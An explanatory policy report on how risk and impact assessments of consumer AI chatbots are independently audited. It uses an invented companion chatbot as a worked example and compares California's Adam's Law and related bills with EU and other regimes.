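# Independent verification of risk and impact assessments for consumer AI products

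## What a risk assessment claims and what it takes to check it

A risk assessment of an AI product is a company's written account of which harms the product may cause, how likely and severe each is, and what the company has done about them. Independent verification means a person or firm outside the company checks the document and reports a conclusion. The products at issue are those people use directly: chatbots, image generators, and companion chatbots built to act as a friend or partner. Much of what goes wrong with them is content-generation harm, meaning harm from what the system writes, draws or says, such as a reply that encourages self-harm or a sexual image of a real person.

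Outside checks matter because the company that writes the assessment also sells the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI developers, describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Companies also keep much of the relevant evidence confidential, often for good reason, so publishing more of it would not fully solve the problem.

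### How a company builds an assessment

The steps that the European Union's AI Act sets out for systems it classes as high-risk serve as a general outline of a risk assessment. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns once the product is on the market, and adopt measures against them. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a rare but fatal outcome can rank above a common nuisance.

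Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Article 9 requires that it "is judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and overall, but does not specify who judges it. Since the provider runs the process, the provider makes the initial decision, usually through a senior employee who signs the document.

Juniper, a companion chatbot invented for this example, is open to users aged 13 and over. One entry in its assessment reads:

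| Part of the entry | What Juniper's maker wrote |
|---|---|
| Harm | Encourages self-harm in a minor |
| Severity | Critical |
| Likelihood without safeguards | High: 200 of 1,000 test messages drew a harmful reply |
| Safeguard | A filter reads every reply and replaces harmful ones with a crisis-line number |
| Likelihood with safeguards | Rare: 2 of 1,000 |
| Residual risk | Low |
| Sign-off | Head of safety, 3 March |

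An impact assessment covers similar ground but starts from the people affected. ISO (2025), the international standards body, describes its guidance as a way to understand how AI systems may affect individuals, groups or society, and as a complement to its separate standard on AI risk management. An impact assessment for Juniper would start with 13-year-olds, their parents and users with an eating disorder, and describe how the product affects each group. Different parties can also be responsible for the two assessments. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for risk management, while the text in Mishcon's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* requires certain organisations that use a system, such as public bodies, to carry out the impact assessment. Where a law treats the two documents alike, the term "risk assessment" covers both.

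### Who checks, and what kind of answer they give

The company's own staff may check the assessment. Many large firms have an internal audit function for such work. It reports directly to the board to keep it independent of the managers whose work it reviews (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). The check is still internal if the company hires outsiders to run this function. A customer may also commission a check, as a school might before giving pupils access to Juniper. An independent check comes from someone outside the company with no stake in the result, although the company often chooses and pays the auditor.

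Sources define the key terms differently. For Brundage and colleagues, verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, evaluation measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and an audit is a systematic review of evidence by a qualified party that provides assurance to others. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, a US government agency, reserves "audit" for independent evaluations against transparent criteria. It treats an audit as broader than a conformity assessment, which shows that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Certification is the formal attestation that follows a conformity assessment. A certificate for a company's management system therefore gives little information about how its chatbot answers a child.

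An audit can check process, outcomes or both. A process check establishes whether the company has the policies, controls and records it says it has. An outcome check establishes whether the harm occurs and how often, by testing the product or examining data on its use. The difference has legal consequences. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Article 10 always requires auditors to test the company's internal controls and to analyse information on whether the company complies, but it requires them to test compliance itself only where they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. The preamble goes further, stating that methods for auditing algorithmic systems should include tests.

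Auditors also state how sure they are. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, defines two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only whether anything suggested a material misstatement. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, gives model wording for both. For Juniper, a reasonable assurance conclusion would read "in our opinion, the company's statement about the filter is reasonably stated", and a limited assurance conclusion would read "nothing came to our attention to indicate that the statement is materially misstated". A reader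 in a hurry could easily confuse the two. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

Neither strength means much without criteria, the benchmarks the auditor judges against. Under the European Commission's audit rules, auditors base their criteria on information about the company's own benchmarks. If Juniper's maker counts anything under 5 harmful replies per 1,000 test messages as success, an auditor could find that the company met its benchmark but remark that the benchmark is poor, and the conclusion would be "positive with comments".

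What auditors can find out depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access lets them examine or alter the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Documentary access covers internal records and interviews with staff. Gomez and colleagues sort the information an internal auditor might want into four groups: structural material such as safety policies and organisation charts, procedural material such as control designs, operational records of incidents, and technical material such as logs and code. An auditor who receives only policies and organisation charts nominally has documentary access but could not check the figures in Juniper's entry.

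### The five claims

Juniper's entry ends with a rating of "low", which holds only if five claims are true: the list of harms is complete, the measurements are sound, the safeguards exist, the safeguards work, and the product on sale is the one the company assessed.

An auditor can show that a company searched well for harms but cannot prove that its list of them is complete. A single overlooked harm is enough to disprove that claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers in aviation and nuclear power work from precise specifications and can trace hazards with methods such as fault tree analysis, which reasons backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. Developers of generative AI, by contrast, discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it.

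The search for hazards is often informal too. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that some leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method of finding hazards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier safety research that a compelling case for safety can hide failure scenarios that nobody examined. There is also no settled view of which hazards to include. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that safety engineers deal with physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm, but it leaves open who decides which hazards to include. That question is pressing for a companion chatbot, since many of its likely harms are psychological.

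Suppose Juniper's list includes self-harm but omits replies that urge a child to hide a crisis from their parents. An auditor might find the gap by reading customer complaints, checking a statute's list of harms, or talking to teenagers and clinicians. The European Commission's audit rules direct auditors to this kind of evidence by requiring them to examine which sources the company used and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected.

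To check the measurements, the auditor needs the 1,000 test messages, the replies, and the rule for calling a reply harmful. The auditor also needs to know whether a member of staff applied that rule or an automated grader did, meaning a language model that labels another system's outputs. Getting similar figures after repeating the test and relabeling a sample of replies by hand would support the claim. The claim would be undermined if no teenager would write the test messages, if the grader misses slang, or if the company picked the pass mark after seeing the results. Article 9 of the AI Act addresses this last problem by requiring tests against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand.

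A correctly counted rate of harmful replies can still mislead if it is measured per message, because a child in distress has a whole conversation. Juniper's figure is 2 harmful replies per 1,000 messages. If a child sends 20 messages as risky as those in the test, and each reply fails independently, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 3.9%, which is arguably too high to call "rare." Deciding how many conversations an auditor must test before a low rate is credible is a separate statistical problem.

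The claim that the filter exists is the easiest to confirm. Design documents and code show that the company built it, and logs from the live service show whether it ran on every reply. A written policy is weaker evidence, because it records an intention. If the filter covers text chat but not Juniper's voice mode, the claim is false for part of the product.

Establishing whether the filter works is harder. The auditor can try to provoke harmful replies, look for them in incident reports and conversation records, and compare results with the filter on and off. The European Commission's audit rules likewise call for comparing how the company addressed a risk before and after it introduced a measure. When no harmful reply appears, an auditor with only black-box access may be unable to tell whether the filter caught one or the model never wrote one, and only the first would be evidence that the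 filter works. Gomez and colleagues also point out that classifiers, the type of program Juniper uses as a filter, miss a measurable share of harmful outputs, and that confidence in them declines as people find new ways around them.

The claim that the product on sale is the one assessed can become false without anyone at the company noticing. Juniper's head of safety signed the assessment on 3 March. In May, the firm that supplies the underlying language model updated it, and a product manager made the filter less strict because users had complained about blocked replies. The assessment then described a version that was no longer on sale. Lee and colleagues say that a company cannot assume a configuration stays fixed after approval, partly because outside suppliers make updates, sometimes without notice. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading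 in some respects within days or weeks, and recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold.

The auditor could confirm or refute this claim using version numbers, change logs and records of the filter's settings. The auditor can also run the same tests through an ordinary customer account and in the company's test environment, and compare the results. Some laws require another review after a substantial modification. Adam's Law, California's statute on chatbots for children, uses that term for an update that materially changes what a chatbot does or how well it performs, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Whether a less strict filter qualifies would probably depend on how much it changes the chatbot's replies.

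### How a process check can pass while an outcome check fails

Suppose two auditors visit Juniper's maker in April, before any of the May changes. One does a process check. She reads the self-harm policy, confirms that the released product includes the filter, and samples 300 replies from the logs, all of which went through the filter. She also finds that the test report is on file and that the head of safety signed the assessment before launch, so the company passes her check.

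The other auditor carries out an outcome check. He sets up accounts for fictional 15-year-olds and runs 500 conversations in which the user mentions feeling low and returns to the subject over about forty messages. In 30 of them, or 6%, Juniper encourages self-harm. The filter checks each reply separately. "That sounds like a good plan" is harmless on its own, but harmful if the user described a plan for self-harm twenty messages earlier. The company had tested only single messages, so its figures did not show the fault.

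Neither auditor made a mistake. The filter existed, ran every time and did what its designers intended. The process auditor could even give reasonable assurance, the stronger kind, that the company follows its policy, but her conclusion would still cover only that. Parents who heard that Juniper had "passed an independent audit" would probably believe something that she never tested. Under rules like the EU's for large platforms, an auditor who was satisfied with the controls and records might not have run the long conversations.

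The outcome check is also limited, because it describes Juniper in April and is out of date by the end of May. To learn whether the company would notice a weakened filter, someone has to do a process check, which means examining how the company approves changes, monitors conversations and handles complaints.

### Evidence on whether verification works

Several kinds of evidence help show how well outside checks work in practice, and none can replace the others. For example, a statute can impose a duty that nobody carries out, and a case report can prove that a failure is possible without showing how common it is.

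| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Legal texts | What must the company assess, and what must an auditor see and do? |
| Statistical theory | How low a rate of harm can a test of a given size support? |
| Studies of auditor access | Which faults can an auditor find with black-box, white-box or documentary access? |
| Experiments | Under controlled conditions, what do auditors find, and what do they report? |
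| Tests of products on the market | How often does a product produce harmful output when someone outside the company tries it? |
| The record of audits already required by law | What have auditors checked and concluded where audits are compulsory? |
| Case reports | How did harm reach a user despite an assessment? |

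## California's law on chatbots for children: the assessment and the audit

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, formally Senate Bill 1119, on 10 September 2026. The legislature named it after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law that requires operators of companion chatbots both to write a comprehensive risk assessment for child users and to submit to independent audits. By that account, neither Connecticut nor Virginia had imposed both duties by mid-September. The first audits are not due until 2029, but the law's text already determines much of what an outsider will be able to verify.

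### Which products and harms the law covers

California defines a companion chatbot as one that can give adaptive, human-like replies, meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to capture some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Customer service bots, some video game bots and stand-alone voice assistants fall outside it. An image generator that cannot hold a conversation presumably does too.

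The duties to assess and audit apply only to operators that admit users under 18. An operator that excludes children must check ages and publish a short account of how it does so, but no auditor has to test whether the check keeps children out.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, lists four covered harms that a child's use of the chatbot might cause:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
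- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The act does not settle whether a company applying the "reasonable child" standard should consider a typical child or a more vulnerable one. The difference could matter a good deal, because a remark that most 15-year-olds would shrug off may badly hurt one with an eating disorder. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that children vary too much in development and resilience for anyone to apply the standard, according to a July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

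The law also has a separate, more concrete list of 14 things that operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing with a child. They include encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, and discouraging the child from taking a health or safety concern to an appropriate adult. The last example covers the harm missing from Juniper's list.

### What the company must write down

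From 1 July 2027, an operator must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm" and describe the operator's methods at a high level. This description must cite the public benchmarks and research the operator consulted, describe any tests of its own, and state what kind of outside help it had in developing new tests. The operator must also take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it identifies. One assessment may cover a group of comparable chatbots.

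A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, which makes products easy to compare. But developers can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, and a benchmark made of single messages would miss the fault in Juniper's filter, which appeared only in long conversations. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify why it ran no other evaluations, but the act sets no standard for the justification. The operator could say that no suitable method existed or that more tests would have delayed the launch, and an auditor would find little basis in the statute for rejecting the second reason.

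The document need not estimate how likely any harm is, which is odd for a risk assessment. From March until mid-August, the bill would have required operators to assess the likelihood of harm every year, along with differences between age groups, known vulnerabilities of children and data from actual use, according to the bill's history in the legislative database of CalMatters (2026), a news organisation. Amendments on 17 August replaced that list with the summary of evaluations. Juniper's maker could now report its rate per message and describe the test in a paragraph without ever calculating the risk over a whole conversation.

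The last amendments, on 28 August, also changed the rules for products already on sale. The previous draft set a deadline of 1 July 2027 for a first assessment and then required another before each major release. The final wording covers only new and substantially modified chatbots. On a literal reading, a chatbot launched in June 2027 would need no assessment until it was substantially modified. Few operators go long without updating a chatbot, but the operator makes the initial judgement about whether an update is substantial.

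Operators must publish a child safety policy, but the public does not get the assessment itself. The policy describes at a high level how operators design the chatbot to prevent covered harms and how they comply with the law's other requirements, but it does not have to include test results.

### When an audit is due

A chatbot already on the market needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, eighteen months after the assessment duty begins. One that launches after that date needs an audit before launch. Further audits follow every two years.

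Until 1 January 2032, an operator with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous calendar year is exempt from the audit section, but not from the assessment. If Juniper's maker had annual revenue of $40 million, it would have to assess its releases from July 2027, but no outsider would have to check those assessments until 2032. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, had argued that audits burden small companies disproportionately. The exemption meets that objection, but revenue is a poor measure of risk because a small companion app can have many teenage users and very few safety staff.

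After its first audit, an operator also needs a new one before it releases a substantial modification if the risk assessment for the update "shows an increased child safety risk". The operator writes that assessment, so it has considerable influence over when the next audit happens.

Juniper's maker would first have to class the weakened filter as a substantial modification and then write a new assessment. If it reran its test of 1,000 single messages and again found 2 harmful replies, the assessment would show no increase in risk, and the next audit could be almost two years away. The 17 August draft would have prevented this delay by requiring an audit before every substantial modification, but a product that changes often would have needed several audits a year.

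### Whether the auditor can test the chatbot or read conversations

The act describes the audit largely as a process check. The auditor assesses the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that compliance requires and reports whether the operator has established and followed suitable policies and practices. The 17 August draft would have required the auditor to report whether the operator had "substantially complied" with the law itself, which is harder to determine and perhaps more useful to know.

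The final report must still cover some evidence about outcomes. It must describe the measures the company took against covered harms and include documentation of the testing that evaluated them. The wording does not specify who does this testing, so the company's own results seem to be enough.

The act entitles the auditor to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit but gives no right to test the chatbot. An auditor who wanted to run long conversations as a fictional 15-year-old could not use the act to demand test accounts or a version with the filter switched off. The act does not forbid such tests, and an operator might agree to them by contract. The auditor could also argue that nobody can responsibly report on measures against harmful replies without trying to provoke some. The operator could respond by handing over its test records, and the wording of the access clause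 would better support the operator.

It is less clear whether an auditor could obtain chat logs. A stored conversation is a record, so "documentation" could include it, and an auditor checking whether children in distress received crisis referrals would have a good reason to request the logs. The operator might reply that aggregate figures are enough. It could also restrict how the auditor handles the logs, since the 28 August amendments added individual privacy to the grounds for imposing security rules on auditors.

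An auditor may also have few logs to read. The 17 August draft would have made operators keep every conversation with a child for as long as the chatbot was in use, plus ten years. The final law requires them to preserve only conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, for at least three years. Even this duty begins only when the operator has alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot. An auditor looking for cases the operator missed may therefore find that the operator has already deleted the conversations. However, a ten-year archive of children's intimate conversations would be a privacy hazard.

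An operator may restrict note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing materials, and require review on its premises. It may do this to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, privacy or public safety. An auditor can read a policy under those conditions, but relabeling several hundred replies by hand to check an automated grader would be much harder without notes.

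### Who sees the findings

The operator receives the full report and writes two summaries. It must send one to the state Attorney General within 30 business days, with a responsible officer's statement, not made under penalty of perjury, that the summary is accurate. It must post the other, a high-level summary of the results, on its website within 90 days, and this is the only document parents and researchers see.

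The Attorney General may obtain the full report "for cause", which the act does not define. The operator may reasonably redact it to protect trade secrets and individual privacy, but must disclose that it has done so and explain why. The report stays confidential, although the Attorney General may use it for enforcement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a nearly identical Assembly bill, says the report is kept confidential to protect proprietary information.

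The Attorney General needs some sign of trouble to request the report, but the document the office routinely receives comes from the company under suspicion. Other signs might come from lawsuits, journalists or the public complaints system that the Attorney General must set up by 1 January 2028.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of the act, including its assessment and audit duties, and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue only over certain safeguards, such as the crisis protocol and the measures against the 14 listed behaviours. A family therefore has no claim under the act merely because an assessment was careless or an audit never took place.

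### Two versions of the audit section

The act contains two versions of section 21814, which governs audits. The longer version has its own rules on auditor independence and applies only if a separate bill, AB 1405, failed. The shorter version leaves out those rules and applies if AB 1405 became law and took effect by 1 January 2027.

The shorter version applies. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists that bill as law from 9 September 2026, the day before Newsom signed Adam's Law. Under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which just meets the deadline. Its registration requirement starts two years later, but that does not change the statute's effective date.

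Both versions have the same provisions on audit dates, access to documents, record-keeping, summaries, redactions and the revenue exemption. They differ in what they require of the auditor:

| Subject | Longer version, which will not apply | Shorter version together with AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Auditor is external and free from the operator's influence | Auditor has no interest or relationship likely to impair its objectivity |
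| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No specific rule beyond the general ban on such interests |
| Payment | Fee may not depend on the result | Reasonable pay is allowed; no express ban on fees that depend on the result |
| Earlier work and jobs | No specific rule | No auditing of one's own work, no job-seeking with the client during the audit, and a 12-month wait for former staff who worked on the subject |
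| Competence | Demonstrated competence and professional auditing standards | A team with the necessary skills, and widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist |
| Extra contents of the report | Names of staff, conflicts of interest, methods, information reviewed | Scope, results and their basis, suggested remedies, limitations and gaps in access |
| Signature | Lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury | Auditor signs a statement that the audit met AB 1405's requirements |

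The enacted bill no longer requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, although the official digest at the top of the bill still describes that requirement. Under AB 1405, an auditor who breaks the rules risks removal from the state register and referral to the Attorney General. The bill also lacks a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result. This may matter less, because such a fee would probably count as an interest that impairs objectivity, though the longer version would have removed any doubt.

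AB 1405 also usefully requires auditors to describe any matter within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any material gap in the evidence, systems or access available to them. If Juniper's maker refused to provide test accounts, and the auditor considered them important, the report should record the refusal. The company's summary for the Attorney General need not mention it, because the list of minimum contents in Adam's Law does not include gaps in access.

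AB 1405 also requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, but Adam's Law lets the operator stop them from copying or keeping materials. Neither law specifies what an auditor should do when both rules apply. Licensed accountants, unlike other auditors, can meet AB 1405's independence and reporting rules largely by following their profession's standards, which is close to what the California Society of Certified Public Accountants had sought.

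California's Government Operations Agency must open the auditor registry by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of this kind without registering. To register, auditors supply their business details, any certifications, the standards they use and the basis for claims about their methods. The state does not examine the auditors, and it publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse them.

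AB 1405's independence rules bind "a registered AI auditor", but the first audits are due by the day registration becomes compulsory, so most of the work will take place in 2028. Unless the agency opens the registry early, the rules may not apply to an auditor who finishes in October 2028. The main safeguard would then be the definition in Adam's Law, which calls for an "independent third-party auditor" but adds no detail.

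### What the earlier proposals would have required

The law was a response to two failed attempts. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using any chatbot that could foreseeably behave in certain harmful ways, because he thought it might amount to a total ban on their use of chatbots. Early in 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, then halted it so that the legislature could act.

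| | Drafts from March to June | Draft of 17 August | Final law | Ballot measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of auditors | Certification by the Attorney General | None | Registration from 2029 | Must meet the Attorney General's standards |
| Detailed audit rules | Attorney General must write them | Attorney General may write them | None from the Attorney General | Attorney General must write them |
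| Regular audits | Every year | Every two years | Every two years | Every year |
| Full report | To the Attorney General | To the Attorney General, with a redacted copy for the public | To the Attorney General on request, for cause | To the Attorney General |
| Right to test outputs | Left to the audit rules | Not stated | Not stated | Required, through test accounts |

The spring drafts would also have given outsiders information about the whole industry. Researchers could have applied for anonymised audit data and, under confidentiality agreements, for information from particular reports. From 2028 the Attorney General would have published an annual summary of compliance rates, common deficiencies and each audit's main findings. Amendments removed the annual summary on 17 August and researcher access on 28 August. Without them, people outside government will find it hard to learn whether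 the audits work.

The ballot measure's testing requirements went further than the final law's. The measure instructed the Attorney General to set standards for red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour) and to require auditors to test the system's actual outputs. It also barred auditors from demanding real users' conversations. An auditor under these rules could well have found the fault in Juniper's long conversations.

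The measure was weaker in other respects. It told companies to assess risks of "severe harm", which meant significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Psychological harm without such an injury did not count, though separate provisions dealt with emotional dependence. Children Now, an advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes" in the measure. OpenAI had helped to write it, and a coalition of child-safety and civil society groups objected to the company writing its own regulation. Still, the measure gave auditors a clearer way to check outcomes than the law that followed.

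### The arguments over compulsory audits

Supporters mostly presented audits as a way to hold companies to their promises. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Los Angeles school district welcomed outside oversight to ensure that the guardrails are "enforced and working as intended". The audit in the final text can establish that a company enforces its policy, but the evidence that the policy works may come entirely from the company.

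Industry groups objected to the audits. The Civil Justice Association of California argued that auditors need clear standards, that even career researchers have not settled how technology affects children, and that no auditing firm has the expertise to settle it. It pointed to European audits that cost millions of dollars, drew on a small pool of qualified auditors and began again as soon as they ended. TechNet, a trade association, argued that outside audits expose sensitive information and do not necessarily make products safer than strong internal evaluation would. It added that lawmakers had removed an audit requirement from SB 243, California's 2025 companion chatbot law, after hearing similar concerns.

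The objection about expertise is partly right. An auditor cannot determine whether six months with a companion chatbot will leave a particular child lonelier, but can count how often the chatbot encourages self-harm when a user describes a plan for it, and the standard for judging those responses is fairly clear. TechNet's comparison with internal evaluation is an empirical claim, and the committee analyses quote no comparative data from either side. The comparison also assumes that the internal evaluation is strong, which an audit would help check.

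Some child-safety groups thought the bill too weak, mainly because of what it would let chatbots do. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted California to borrow from a New York bill, and the committee linked their request to a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a similar ban. If simulated friendship is the hazard, an audit of the safeguards around it does not address the main problem. The final law forbids a chatbot to simulate romantic interest in a child, but the 28 August amendments removed a ban on expressing emotional attachment. Parent Collective was listed as an opponent by the final vote. The bill passed the Assembly by 69 votes to 4 and the Senate by 39 to 0.

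Lawmakers changed the audit provisions in ways that match several industry requests. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had wanted the legislature, rather than the Attorney General, to define the role of audits, and TechNet had objected to auditors sending their reports to the state. It is unclear from the drafts why lawmakers agreed to each change, and some amendments had other supporters. For example, Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill covering all users, had recommended audits every two years.

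### Voluntary verification under SB 813

A third law, SB 813, creates a separate credential for auditors. The final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to develop a system by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must set out their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result.

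SB 813 expressly creates no duty to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, and Adam's Law does not require its auditors to be IVOs. Auditors must register with California, which mostly involves supplying information, but the IVO credential, which involves a review of their expertise, is optional. A careful operator might still choose an IVO, but the law allows operators to use any registered auditor that meets AB 1405's general rules.

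Companies have an incentive to choose an IVO partly because its audit can help them in court. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's use of a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a family sues Juniper's maker, which produces a favourable audit. The court can weigh the audit as evidence of care, but the family can respond that the auditor tested only single messages, while their child had a conversation of forty messages. Both sides will therefore want to examine the audit's scope.

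According to the same Assembly committee, an earlier draft included an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond minimum compliance and achieved demonstrable safety outcomes. The final act omits it. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, defended the need for "effective guardrails" in a statement that CIO Dive reported. How much the designation means will depend on criteria the agency has yet to write.

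### The national debate

People outside California also disagree about whether to rely on outside audits or self-regulation. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, about harmful conversations with children. According to the Assembly committee, the attorneys general urged the companies to accept independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, and to share regular child-safety impact assessments with auditors and regulators. They also asked the companies to let academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release and publish their findings without company approval.

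Unlike the attorneys general's letter, which is not binding, Adam's Law can compel an audit. But it gives regulators only a summary unless they have cause to ask for more, and it gives academics no access. For companies that prefer internal evaluation, this is milder outside scrutiny than the attorneys general had in mind.

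## Requirements in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union already requires some of what the attorneys general asked for, including yearly outside audits and access for researchers, but only from very large online services. In the United Kingdom, a regulator checks companies' assessments when it sees reason to. China sets pass marks for a model's output. The important points in each case are what the company must assess, who checks the result, what the checker may see, and what the public learns.

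### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess their "systemic risks" every year, and again before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or elections, and serious harm to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being, which would include harm from a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

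Under Article 35, the company must adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. The word "effective" gives an auditor some basis for assessing outcomes, because a filter that runs on every reply but misses harmful ones is arguably not effective.

Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but may not hire a firm that sold it related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, or keep the same firm for more than ten years in a row. The fee may not depend on the audit's result, a ban that California's final law lacks. The Commission's 2024 audit rules require reasonable assurance, which is stronger than limited assurance, on each duty.

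The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises, and answer questions orally or in writing. If the auditor could not examine something, they must explain why in the report. The auditor still mostly decides whether anyone tests the product.

The public also learns more than it will in California. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it along with the risk assessment results, the measures it took and its response to the auditor's recommendations. It may remove confidential information from the public versions, but regulators receive the full documents.

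Article 40 lets regulators and researchers check a company without relying on its auditor. Regulators can demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works. Researchers can apply through a national regulator for non-public data to study systemic risks or whether the company's measures against them work. They must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. These rules suit social media posts better than chatbot conversations, which are private and often intimate, and it is uncertain how many chat logs a researcher could obtain.

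### ChatGPT's designation

ChatGPT is now subject to these duties. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (press release, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The 31 August designations brought the total number of designated services to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

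The Commission's announcement gives no date for the first audit. Article 37 requires one at least every year, so the first report should be due by about January 2028, a year after the duties begin. The first platforms the Commission designated followed this timetable, with duties from August 2023 and audit reports due a year later. If publication takes another three months, the public might not see an audit of ChatGPT until spring 2028.

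It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties now apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They had argued as early as 2023 that ChatGPT should be treated as a search engine, because web access would let people search, in principle, all websites. An audit confined to search could miss a conversation in which a teenager spends forty messages telling ChatGPT about feeling low, because those messages may never trigger a search.

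The Commission's wording suggests a broader reading. Its announcement refers to the whole service and its algorithms, and lists negative effects on minors and on users' mental well-being among the risks that the newly designated services must assess. The Commission also describes ChatGPT as a hybrid that can answer questions and search the web, as TechCentral.ie reported in *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to settle many of the open questions.

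Most companion apps are too small for these requirements to apply. Juniper could have a million teenage users in Europe and never face a DSA audit. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* points out that designation also starts from user numbers that the companies themselves report. A designated platform does have to include a chatbot inside it, such as Grok on X, in its own assessment.

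### The AI Act: when a company may check its own product

The AI Act's requirements depend on the type of use, regardless of the number of users. The act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, which do not include ordinary consumer chatbots or image generators. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education or recruitment. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that must undergo outside assessment under certain EU product laws.

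Providers assess their own systems for nearly every purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the Act, notes that biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that currently involve notified bodies, the outside organisations that national authorities approve to assess products.

| Consumer product | Status under the AI Act | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
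|---|---|---|
| General chatbot or image generator | Not high-risk | Nobody |
| Text-only companion chatbot | Not high-risk | Nobody |
| Companion that infers emotions from a user's voice or face | High-risk, as a biometric system | The provider, if it fully applied official EU standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Software that a school uses to grade pupils | High-risk, as an education system | The provider |
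| App that diagnoses depression | Usually high-risk, as a medical device | Usually a notified body |
| Toy with an AI safety component | High-risk if toy law calls for outside assessment | A notified body, or the manufacturer if it applied official standards covering both the toy and the AI requirements |

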